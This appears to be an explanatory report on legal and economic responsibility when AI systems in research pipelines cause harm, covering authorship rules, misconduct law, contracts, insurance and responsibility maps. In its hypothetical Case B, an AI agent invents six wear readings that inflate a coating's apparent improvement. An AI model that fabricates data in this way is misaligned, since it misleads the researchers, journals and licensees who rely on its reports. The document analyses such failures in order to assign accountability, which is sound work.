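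Courts can still overturn a finding made under a broader standard. In 2013 an earlier Danish committee found the physiologist Bente Klarlund Pedersen guilty of scientific dishonesty, partly because she hadn't noticed a co-author's manipulated images. A Danish high court overturned the decision in 2015.

### Why journals won't accept a model as an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. Authors must have contributed substantially to the work, helped write or revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. A model can arguably meet the first two conditions but not the last, because nobody can penalise it for a false answer, and its developer may have withdrawn it by the time anyone finds a mistake in the work.

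The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, gives the further reason that a model isn't a legal entity, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement. Both committees want human authors to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for whatever it produced.

Under the ICMJE's wording, being accountable means agreeing to make sure that any questions about the accuracy or integrity of the work are properly investigated and resolved. It doesn't mean guaranteeing that every number is right. The investigator in Case B wouldn't break this agreement by making an honest mistake, but would by refusing to look at L's files after the other group failed to repeat the result.

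Members of large collaborations routinely put their names to analyses they couldn't have done themselves. They can rely on the colleague who did the work, partly because that colleague also has a reputation to lose. The investigator in Case B has no such colleague, so it is reasonable to expect someone who publishes an agent's analysis to do more checking.

As of December 2026, neither ORI nor any court appears to have published a ruling on research data that an AI system invented. The closest decision is about invented citations. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, wrote an expert declaration for Minnesota in a case about its ban on election deepfakes. The declaration, which he drafted with help from GPT-4o, cited two articles that didn't exist. A federal judge excluded it in January 2025. She expected an expert who signs a statement under penalty of perjury to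 check its sources, though she didn't object to the use of AI.

Some researchers list models as authors anyway. In December 2022 the journal *Oncoscience* published an article on the drug rapamycin whose authors were ChatGPT and Alex Zhavoronkov, head of the drug discovery company Insilico Medicine. Agents4Science, an online conference that researchers at Stanford organised in October 2025, required an AI system to be the first author of each paper. It also used AI reviewers and accepted 48 papers.

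The best argument for listing an agent as an author is honesty. If an agent designed the experiments, analysed the results and wrote the draft, a paper that names only the investigator misleads readers about who did the work. But authors can disclose the agent's role without listing it as an author. Agents4Science itself had authors fill in a checklist of how much AI had contributed to each stage of the research, which would be useful in any journal.

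Listing the agent wouldn't protect the investigator, because only an individual can be a respondent under Part 93, and whoever submits a paper is reporting its results. If anything, a form stating that AI did nearly all the analysis would help U show that the investigator knew how much depended on the agent.

A June 2025 paper criticising Apple's research on reasoning models illustrates the practical problem. It listed "C. Opus", meaning Anthropic's Claude Opus, as first author. The paper spread widely and contained mathematical errors. Its human co-author, Alex Lawsen, had to explain that he had written it as a joke.

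### Correcting the paper without blaming anyone

COPE advises editors to consider retracting a paper if they have clear evidence that its findings are unreliable, whether because of misconduct or an honest mistake. Retraction is meant to warn readers rather than punish authors, so a journal could retract the paper in Case B even if U cleared the investigator completely.

Whether it should depends on how much the invented readings matter. Suppose the old coating survives 1,000 strokes on average, and the 34 real readings for the new one average 1,010. If the six invented readings average 1,300, the overall average is

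(34 × 1,010 + 6 × 1,300) / 40 ≈ 1,054.

The six invented readings raised the improvement from 1% to more than 5%. Without them the main claim fails, so the journal should retract the paper. If they had averaged 1,010, like the real ones, a correction might be enough, although readers would still want to know where they came from.

Journals shouldn't wait for a verdict on the author. Wayne State received the complaint about Kreipke in February 2011, and his exclusion from federal funding began more than seven years later. By the time the judge ruled, the journal had already retracted the papers ORI wanted withdrawn. Part 93 allows U to tell editors about a case still under way and to acknowledge that published data may be unreliable.

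The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) can seek a correction as well as a penalty. In Sauer's case, ORI says it proposed to ban him from advisory roles and to notify the journal *PLoS One* that one of his papers needed retraction or correction. The case for telling the journal would have been just as strong if nobody had been at fault.

### Repayment and lawsuits

Misconduct proceedings don't compensate anyone, but other laws can make U or the investigator pay. The False Claims Act is probably the most expensive of these for U. It could apply only if U used the invented readings in a grant application or progress report, because the paper in Case B isn't itself a claim for government money.

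As with certifications about DNA suppliers, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard count as knowledge. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed, and that awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that a claim is false is enough. An investigator who avoids finding out whether the agent invents data is therefore more exposed under this Act than under Part 93.

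The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Suppose U knowingly relied on the wear results to win a $2 million grant. If a court treated the whole grant as the loss, U would owe $6 million before penalties. A federal appeals court measured the loss this way in 2012, in a case about a training grant at Cornell.

Most such cases settle. Duke University agreed in 2019 to pay $112.5 million over research misconduct involving 30 federal grants, as *Defining “recklessness”* notes. In December 2025 the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston agreed to pay $15 million over grants linked to papers with duplicated or altered images.

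State universities have more protection. Kreipke sued Wayne State under the False Claims Act, alleging grant fraud. The courts dismissed his case because the university is an arm of the state of Michigan and therefore not a "person" under the Act. If U is a state university, a whistleblower's lawsuit against it could fail for the same reason, even if the evidence is strong.

Private parties who lost money might sue for deceit. In England, they would have to show that the investigator knew the statement was false, didn't believe it, or didn't care whether it was true. The House of Lords held in *Derry v Peek* (1889) that a false statement isn't deceit if the person making it honestly believes it, even if they were careless. US law also generally requires more than carelessness. The investigator who ignored an earlier invented reading might be liable, but the one who sincerely ran a useless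 check would not.

*Negligent misrepresentation* requires only carelessness, but courts limit who can sue. Under the US Restatement of Torts, someone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business is generally liable only to the limited group the information is meant to guide, and only for certain kinds of transaction. Suppose the investigator sends the draft to P, knowing that P will use it to decide whether to license the coating. P pays for the licence, builds a production line, and then discovers that the coating lasts no longer than P's old one. P has a plausible claim, particularly if U stood to earn royalties.

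The research group that spent a year trying to repeat the result probably can't recover its costs. The investigator published the paper for anyone to read, and courts are reluctant to make authors liable to every reader. In 2013 a federal appeals court also refused to let a drug company sue over a scientific article's conclusions, reasoning that disputed scientific conclusions are similar to opinions. But the court pointed out that the company hadn't accused the researchers of fabricating data, so the investigator in Case B might not get the same protection.

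## Contracts, insurance and proposals for naming the responsible party in advance

If P licensed the coating in Case B because of the invented data, its lawyers would read the contract with U before considering a suit for misrepresentation. Companies can agree in advance who will bear a loss, mostly through four kinds of clause. A *warranty* is a promise that something is true, for instance that S's simulator misses no more than 5% of hazardous compounds. A *cap* limits how much one side can recover from the other. An *indemnity* is one side's promise to pay what the other owes to an outsider. *Acceptable-use terms* list what a customer may not do, and a customer who breaks them may have to pay an indemnity.

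### What a model provider and a cloud laboratory promise

Suppose M uses the same terms as Anthropic. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic supplies its models and their outputs "as is" and doesn't promise that they are accurate. The customer must judge whether an output suits its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". Neither side can recover lost profits from the other, or more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months. This cap applies even to claims for negligence or strict product liability.

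The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, which are lopsided. Anthropic will defend a customer sued for infringing intellectual property, but offers nothing similar if an output injures someone. The customer must defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims "related to" the customer's inputs, or to uses that break the usage policy. The investigator's prompts are inputs, and so are the toxicity scores that U's pipeline feeds back to the model. If the technician sued M, M could therefore argue that U has to pay, even though M's model proposed 212. U would reply that the claim is about an output, and the wording leaves room for both arguments.

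L's terms might resemble Emerald Cloud Lab's *ECL Terms of Service Agreement* (2023). Emerald runs experiments in California for remote customers, and it makes them responsible for ensuring that their experiments aren't a hazard to its staff. Customers also state that their experiments won't "pose a danger to anyone" and warrant that the experiments "are not objectively dangerous to one skilled in the art". L would prefer to sue on the first promise, because U would have broken it as soon as L's robots made 212, whatever U knew at the time. U would probably have kept the second, because a skilled chemist might have seen nothing wrong with 212.

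Emerald's customers must also indemnify it against any outsider's claim about their use of the laboratory. Read literally, this clause would make U pay even if the technician was hurt because L hadn't provided respirators. But Delaware law governs the agreement, and Delaware courts enforce an indemnity for a company's own negligence only if the wording is unmistakably clear. The clause doesn't mention negligence, so L might have to bear any loss caused by its own negligence.

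Another clause in Emerald Cloud Lab's terms, last updated in October 2023, fits automated pipelines badly. The laboratory "may be used only by a human being", through Emerald's interface and programming tools, and scripts that go beyond the intended use need written permission. If L had the same clause and M's model placed the order for 212 at 2 a.m., U might be in breach as soon as the order was placed.

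Liability caps affect U the most. Emerald limits its liability to what the customer paid for the specific experiment. Suppose a court orders U to pay the technician $2 million, although M, S and L were careless too. M and S each cap their liability at what U paid them in the past 12 months, which was $30,000 for M and $50,000 for S. L has a cap like Emerald's, and U paid it $4,000 for the batch. U can recover at most $84,000 from the three, about 4% of what it paid the technician. If L had charged $39, the starting price at Ginkgo's Cloud Lab, U could recover at most $39 from L.

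Ginkgo's *General Terms & Conditions* (2025), which cover the equipment, software and services it sells to laboratories, also have a 12-month cap, but theirs doesn't apply to damages for negligence. Customers must still indemnify Ginkgo if their own protocols injure somebody. Under terms like these, U could recover much more from L if U proved that L had been careless about respirators.

It would have to prove this in the forum each contract specifies. Anthropic sends disputes to a single arbitrator in San Francisco, or in Dublin for European customers. Emerald also uses arbitration in the San Francisco area, while Ginkgo's disputes go to the courts in Boston. U could end up arguing with M before one arbitrator and with L before another, and it could lose both cases if the first decided that the injury was mostly L's fault and the second that it was mostly M's.

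### Why these clauses don't bind the injured customer

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. P's customer never accepted M's or L's terms, so neither company can use its cap against the customer. The rule also works against outsiders. Emerald's agreement gives no rights to anyone who isn't a party, so a technician couldn't enforce U's promise that its experiments were safe.

A disclaimer on the tin wouldn't help P much, even though the customer did buy something from P. The new EU product liability directive doesn't let P exclude its liability. In the US, the commercial code that nearly every state has adopted presumes that it is unconscionable to limit damages for injuries from consumer goods. English law doesn't allow a business to exclude liability for injuries that its negligence causes.

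Companies can still divide the cost of damages among themselves afterwards. In a 1987 English Court of Appeal case, the owner of an excavator had hired it out with a driver, who carelessly killed a man. The dead man's widow recovered damages from the owner, who used the hire contract to recover them from the hirer. The court allowed this because the law protects victims, and the widow still received her damages.

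Contracts matter more when the loss is purely financial, because the directive doesn't cover it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the losses themselves. P is in a similar position in Case B. If U licensed the coating without any warranty about the wear data, P may have only its claim for misrepresentation, and a well-drafted licence could exclude most of that too.

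M's terms could also affect the misconduct inquiry. Anthropic requires customers to tell their users that factual statements in outputs "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy". If U passed on this notice, it would be the kind of written warning that can help prove recklessness, though it is very general and doesn't mention invented measurements.

### Where economists would put the loss

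In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place a loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Suppose S could compile its error rates by chemical family for $20,000, and all its customers could use them. U would have to spend $800,000 to find the same weakness by testing 400 compounds at $2,000 each. S should therefore bear losses from the hidden weakness. By the same reasoning, U should bear losses from running too many candidates, because U chooses the number.

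If bargaining were easy, companies might arrive at this division themselves. U would offer S a higher price for a simulator with a real warranty, and S would accept if it could reduce the risk cheaply. In practice U clicks "accept" on standard terms, and the loss falls on the customer whether or not the customer could have avoided it. Making customers judge whether an output suits their purpose makes sense for something like the toxicity cutoff, which they understand better than M does, but less sense for a flaw in the model that only M could find.

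#### Shared losses weaken everyone's incentive

Dividing a loss among several parties also creates an incentive problem. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), by the economist Bengt Holmström, shows that when members of a group share what they produce and nobody can observe how hard each one works, no way of dividing the whole output gives everyone the right incentive, because each does all of their own work but receives only part of the benefit.

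The same reasoning applies to sharing a loss. Suppose each party *i* spends *xᵢ* on safety and bears a share *sᵢ* of the total expected harm *H*. It will choose *xᵢ* to minimise

*xᵢ* + *sᵢH*.

A party that bears a share *sᵢ* of the harm stops spending on precautions when one more dollar would reduce the total harm by less than 1/*sᵢ* dollars. If M, S, L, U and P each bear a fifth, each ignores any precaution that prevents less than five dollars of harm per dollar spent. For example, S wouldn't spend $300,000 to prevent $1 million of expected harm, because its own share of the saving is only $200,000. Getting the right amount of care from everybody would require each share to be 1, which is impossible because the five shares have to add up to 1.

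Holmström's solution was to bring in an outsider, which here could be the state. If an injury caused $5 million in harm, each of the five parties could pay $5 million, with $5 million of the total going to the victim and the other $20 million to the state. All five would then have a strong incentive to be careful, but they would have an equally strong incentive to hide accidents.

Negligence law can avoid the problem without collecting the loss five times. If four parties took reasonable care and one didn't, the careless one bears the whole loss. But this works only if a court can tell who was careful, which requires good logs and a clear idea of what each party was supposed to do.

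#### Parties that can't pay

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses why companies that couldn't pay for the harm they might cause take too little care, as a laboratory might by skipping pathogen screening to save money. How far their care falls short depends on the liability rule.

Suppose S could spend $60,000 on a validation study that lowers the yearly chance of a $10 million injury from 2% to 0.5%. The study prevents $150,000 of expected harm, so S should do it. But if S has only $1 million, the study saves S only $15,000 under strict liability, and S will skip it. The study saves S more than it costs only if S has more than $4 million in assets (0.015 × $4 million = $60,000).

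Under negligence the threshold is $3 million in assets, if courts would consider S careless without the study and careful with it. The study then removes all of S's liability, so S saves the full 2% of its assets (0.02 × $3 million = $60,000). A company with $3.5 million would do the study under negligence but not under strict liability. This is an argument against extending strict liability to small software vendors unless they must also carry insurance.

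A contractual cap on liability can lead a rich company to behave like one with few assets. If S has $500 million but can owe U at most $50,000, the losses U can pass on to S give it almost no reason to do the study. S's main concern would then be direct lawsuits from injured people, who find it hardest to learn that S was involved.

### What insurers did in 2026

Insurance can make sure there is money to pay for harm. Most US businesses have a *general liability* policy, which covers injuries to outsiders and damage to their property. Until recently, these policies didn't mention AI, and insurers paid for AI-related losses because nothing excluded them. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI" and compares it to the "silent cyber" coverage of twenty years ago, which ended when insurers excluded hacking losses and began selling separate policies for them.

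In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms most US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of them:

| Form | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation |
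| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work |

It is hard to tell how many businesses have lost cover. In July, an executive at Verisk, which owns ISO, told Jergler that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting the forms he had helped write. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August, and no replacement cover among state-licensed insurers' regulated products. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that by November the exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies. S would probably rely on a professional liability policy if a customer sued over a wrong score.

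P could lose its cover without using any AI itself. Form CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code, according to Lyons. M's model easily fits this definition. US courts often read "arising out of" broadly, and 212 would not exist without M's model. P's insurer could therefore refuse to pay for the customer's asthma because software at another company had proposed the ingredient three years earlier, even though the same coating would be covered if a chemist had thought of 212.

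P has some good replies. The insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies, and courts usually resolve unclear wording in favour of the policyholder. P can also argue that the asthma arose out of a chemical, and that people chose to sell it. But the insurer's best evidence would be the execution log, which traces 212 back to M's model, so companies that keep good logs may find it harder to claim on their insurance.

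(The technician's position is better, because workers' compensation is a separate kind of insurance and pays for workplace injuries whether or not AI was involved.)

Insurers do have a reason to worry about AI, because one flaw can cause claims from many customers at once. If 1,000 laboratories each have a 1% chance per year of a $5 million claim, and the claims are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will almost never see more than 20. It can charge each laboratory $50,000 a year plus expenses. If the claims instead all come from a flaw in S's simulator, which every laboratory uses, the average is still ten a year, but the insurer would see no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other year. Those claims would total $5 billion, which is a century's premiums.

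The Verisk executive argued that without exclusions, some insurers might "just walk away from the risk". But John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, worried that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a market with no clear standard, in which policies that still don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims. U should ask M, S and L for their actual policies, since a certificate that they are "insured" could easily fail to mention an AI exclusion.

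### Six proposals

Most proposals for naming a responsible party in advance are meant either to make it easier to identify who is responsible or to make sure someone can pay for the harm. The table compares six of them.

| Proposal | Who pays the injured person | Cost of running it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility map | Whoever the law already makes liable | Staff time and negotiation with suppliers | Companies may refuse to sign for duties that a court could hold them to |
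| Human guarantor | Usually the guarantor's employer | A few hours per paper, but years for 100,000 compounds | A signature means little without control |
| Liability channelled to the operator | U | Few lawsuits, but a large insurance policy | S and M have less reason to be careful |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, out of premiums | Premiums and inspections | Insurers have little data and may refuse to sell |
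| No-fault fund | Everyone who pays the levy | The levy and an agency to assess claims | Careful and careless laboratories may pay the same |
| Legal personality for AI | The AI system, from whatever money it has | A register and a required minimum of capital | The system may have almost no money |

King suggests keeping human guarantors for the integrity of papers that an AI system has contributed to, much like the "AI guarantor" that Hosseini and colleagues propose. This takes little work for a paper, but far more if every output needs a guarantor. At ten minutes each, 100,000 compounds would take one person about nine working years.

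Supporters of the proposal know that naming someone isn't enough. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) would require a human to give final sign-off where rules demand an answerable person, such as when safety-critical engineering is released, but only if the signer can exercise real control. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) allows a machine to do the experimental work while researchers plan it, check it and decide what happens next, and it rejects "formal attribution without substantive control". The named person, like any approver, can meet that standard much more easily in Case B than in Case A.

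Nuclear law is the best-known example of channelling liability to the operator. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions of the 1960s, victims of a reactor accident can claim only from the plant's operator, who must pay regardless of fault and must hold insurance. The operator generally can't recover from a supplier unless their contract expressly allows it or somebody caused the damage deliberately. Suppliers wanted this rule because one accident could have bankrupted them.

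After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, victims knew whom to claim against because Japanese law made the operator, Tepco, solely liable. In 2016 a court rejected a lawsuit against the companies that had supplied the reactors. But Tepco's insurance for the plant covered ¥120 billion, and compensation eventually exceeded ¥10 trillion, most of which the government had to provide.

If the law channelled liability to U, the technician wouldn't need to know that M or S existed. In Holmström's terms, U's share of the loss would be 1 and everyone else's 0, so U would have a strong reason to run fewer candidates and choose its suppliers carefully. But S would have even less reason to study its simulator's weaknesses. U could fix this by insisting on a right to recover from S when S hides a known weakness. A large university might get S to agree, but a small one would probably have to accept S's standard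 terms. Nuclear operators are also few, licensed and closely inspected, whereas anyone with a credit card may soon be able to run a discovery pipeline.

Compulsory insurance addresses Shavell's problem. In Britain, a 2018 law makes the insurer of a self-driving car pay the people it injures, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, up to €2 million for a death or injury, and requiring them to carry insurance. The Commission's 2022 proposal included neither requirement.

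An insurer can also make laboratories safer by charging less to those that use respirators, or by refusing to cover those that don't. That works only if the insurer can see what a laboratory does. Otherwise a careless laboratory pays the same premium as a careful one, and the insurer pays for its accidents. It would also be odd for a legislature to require coverage in 2027 that many insurers excluded in 2026. It could start by requiring a modest minimum for laboratories that make untested compounds, because insurers at least have experience with chemical injuries.

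**A no-fault fund** would pay injured people whether or not anyone was careless. The US has had one for vaccines since 1988, funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. In the earlier example, the expected loss was $250 for each compound that passed S's simulator, so a levy of that amount would cover the harm but not the cost of assessing claims. U would pay more if it ran more candidates, which is an advantage over negligence law.

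A flat levy wouldn't reward U for choosing safer compounds, although the fund could charge more for risky chemical families. Proving causation is a bigger problem. The vaccine fund has a table of recognised injuries, and a claimant whose illness fits the table doesn't normally have to prove that the vaccine caused it. No one could write such a table for newly created compounds. The technician wouldn't have to argue about fault but would still have to show that 212 causes asthma.

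Legal personality for AI would let the technician sue the model itself. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and by 2020 the Parliament opposed it too.

Making an AI system a legal person isn't absurd in itself, since companies are legal persons and nobody thinks they have feelings. But companies have assets and directors. As King points out, an AI system can't compensate anyone or suffer the ordinary consequences of misconduct. M could deliberately make its model judgment-proof by giving it only the legal minimum of capital.

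Legal personality for the model would have one advantage in England, where U might then be vicariously liable for the model's mistakes, as it would be for a careless toxicologist's. But a one-line statute could make U liable for its software without making the software a legal person.

### Four risk roles inside one company

A responsibility map is easiest to draw up inside a single company, and the EU already has a model for this. Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a part of the code that deals with who manages the most serious risks. Developers must allocate four responsibilities:

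- *Risk ownership* belongs to the managers whose decisions create the risk.
- *Support and monitoring* belongs to people who help those managers and keep track of the risk.
- *Assurance* means checking independently that the whole arrangement works.
- *Oversight* belongs to the board or a committee of it.

Developers must also give these people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information, which is where many such schemes fail.

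The code doesn't cover cloud laboratories, but L could copy it. Its head of operations would be responsible for the risk from untested powders, and its chemical hygiene officer would record how often technicians opened the enclosure. An auditor would check whether the technicians wore respirators, and would report to the board if the head of operations ignored the problem. These roles need to be separate because the head of operations also has to keep the robots running.

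M, S, L, U and P aren't one company, so they would have to assign these roles by contract.

### A responsibility map for the coating pipeline

King wants every autonomous scientific system to have a responsibility map before anyone uses it. The institution would name who may authorise each kind of experiment, who monitors it, who can suspend it and who verifies the conclusions. It would also name who investigates failures, who reports incidents and who is finally accountable. King would assign responsibility according to who controls the action, who knows of the risk or can foresee it, who can prevent the harm and who has a formal duty.

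These criteria can point in different directions, as with S's knowledge and the investigator's control. But formal duty is different from the other three because the parties can choose it. They can give a duty to whoever has the control and capacity, and then require others to supply the missing knowledge. A short map for the invented pipeline might look like this:

| Action | Who answers for it | What they need |
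|---|---|---|
| Set the goal, the cutoff and the number of candidates | The investigator at U | S's miss rates for each chemical family |
| Approve each new chemical family before L makes any of it | A named chemist at L | Structures, scores, S's warnings and the power to refuse |
| Monitor runs and clear jams | The shift leader at L | A stop button, and respirators for all untested powders |
| Halt a run for reasons L can't see | The safety officer at U | A phone line to L that somebody answers at night |
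| Report newly discovered weaknesses | One named manager each at M and S | A list of customers using the affected version |
| Check data before publication | A researcher at U from outside the project | L's original instrument files |
| Approve the formula for sale | The head of product safety at P | P's own toxicity tests and L's health reports |
| Investigate injuries and false results | U's research office, with an outside expert | Logs from all five organisations |
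| Pay first, and recover from others later | U for the technician's losses beyond workers' compensation; P for customers | Insurance without an AI exclusion, and contracts without tiny caps |

L's chemist approves families of compounds because nobody could properly review hundreds of individual compounds a day. Approving by family also suits the way S's simulator fails. In Case A, the chemist would have seen S's warning about 212's family and could have asked for a test before the robots made a full batch. Even if S had known of no weakness, the respirator rule would still have protected the technician. In Case B, the outside researcher would have noticed the six missing readings.

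The map would have no legal effect if U simply attached it to an order. Emerald's terms exclude any conditions a customer adds in its own paperwork, and Anthropic accepts amendments only if both sides sign them. Both companies can also change their standard terms. Emerald's changes take effect as soon as it posts them, and Anthropic's normally take effect after 30 days. U would need to negotiate a contract with each supplier stating that the map overrides the standard terms.

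Suppliers have a good reason to refuse. If S promises to report weaknesses within a week and then misses the deadline, the technician's lawyer can use the broken promise against it, so a vaguer contract is safer for S. U can offer to pay more, but it would be more likely to succeed if research funders or insurers required a signed map from everyone, because S then couldn't win business by refusing.

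Pipelines may also change suppliers faster than lawyers can revise a contract. In the economy of trading agents that Tomašev and colleagues imagine, U's agent might find L's robots busy one night and send the order for 212 to a cheaper laboratory that does not know about the map. U can prevent this with a simple technical rule restricting its agent to laboratories that have signed.
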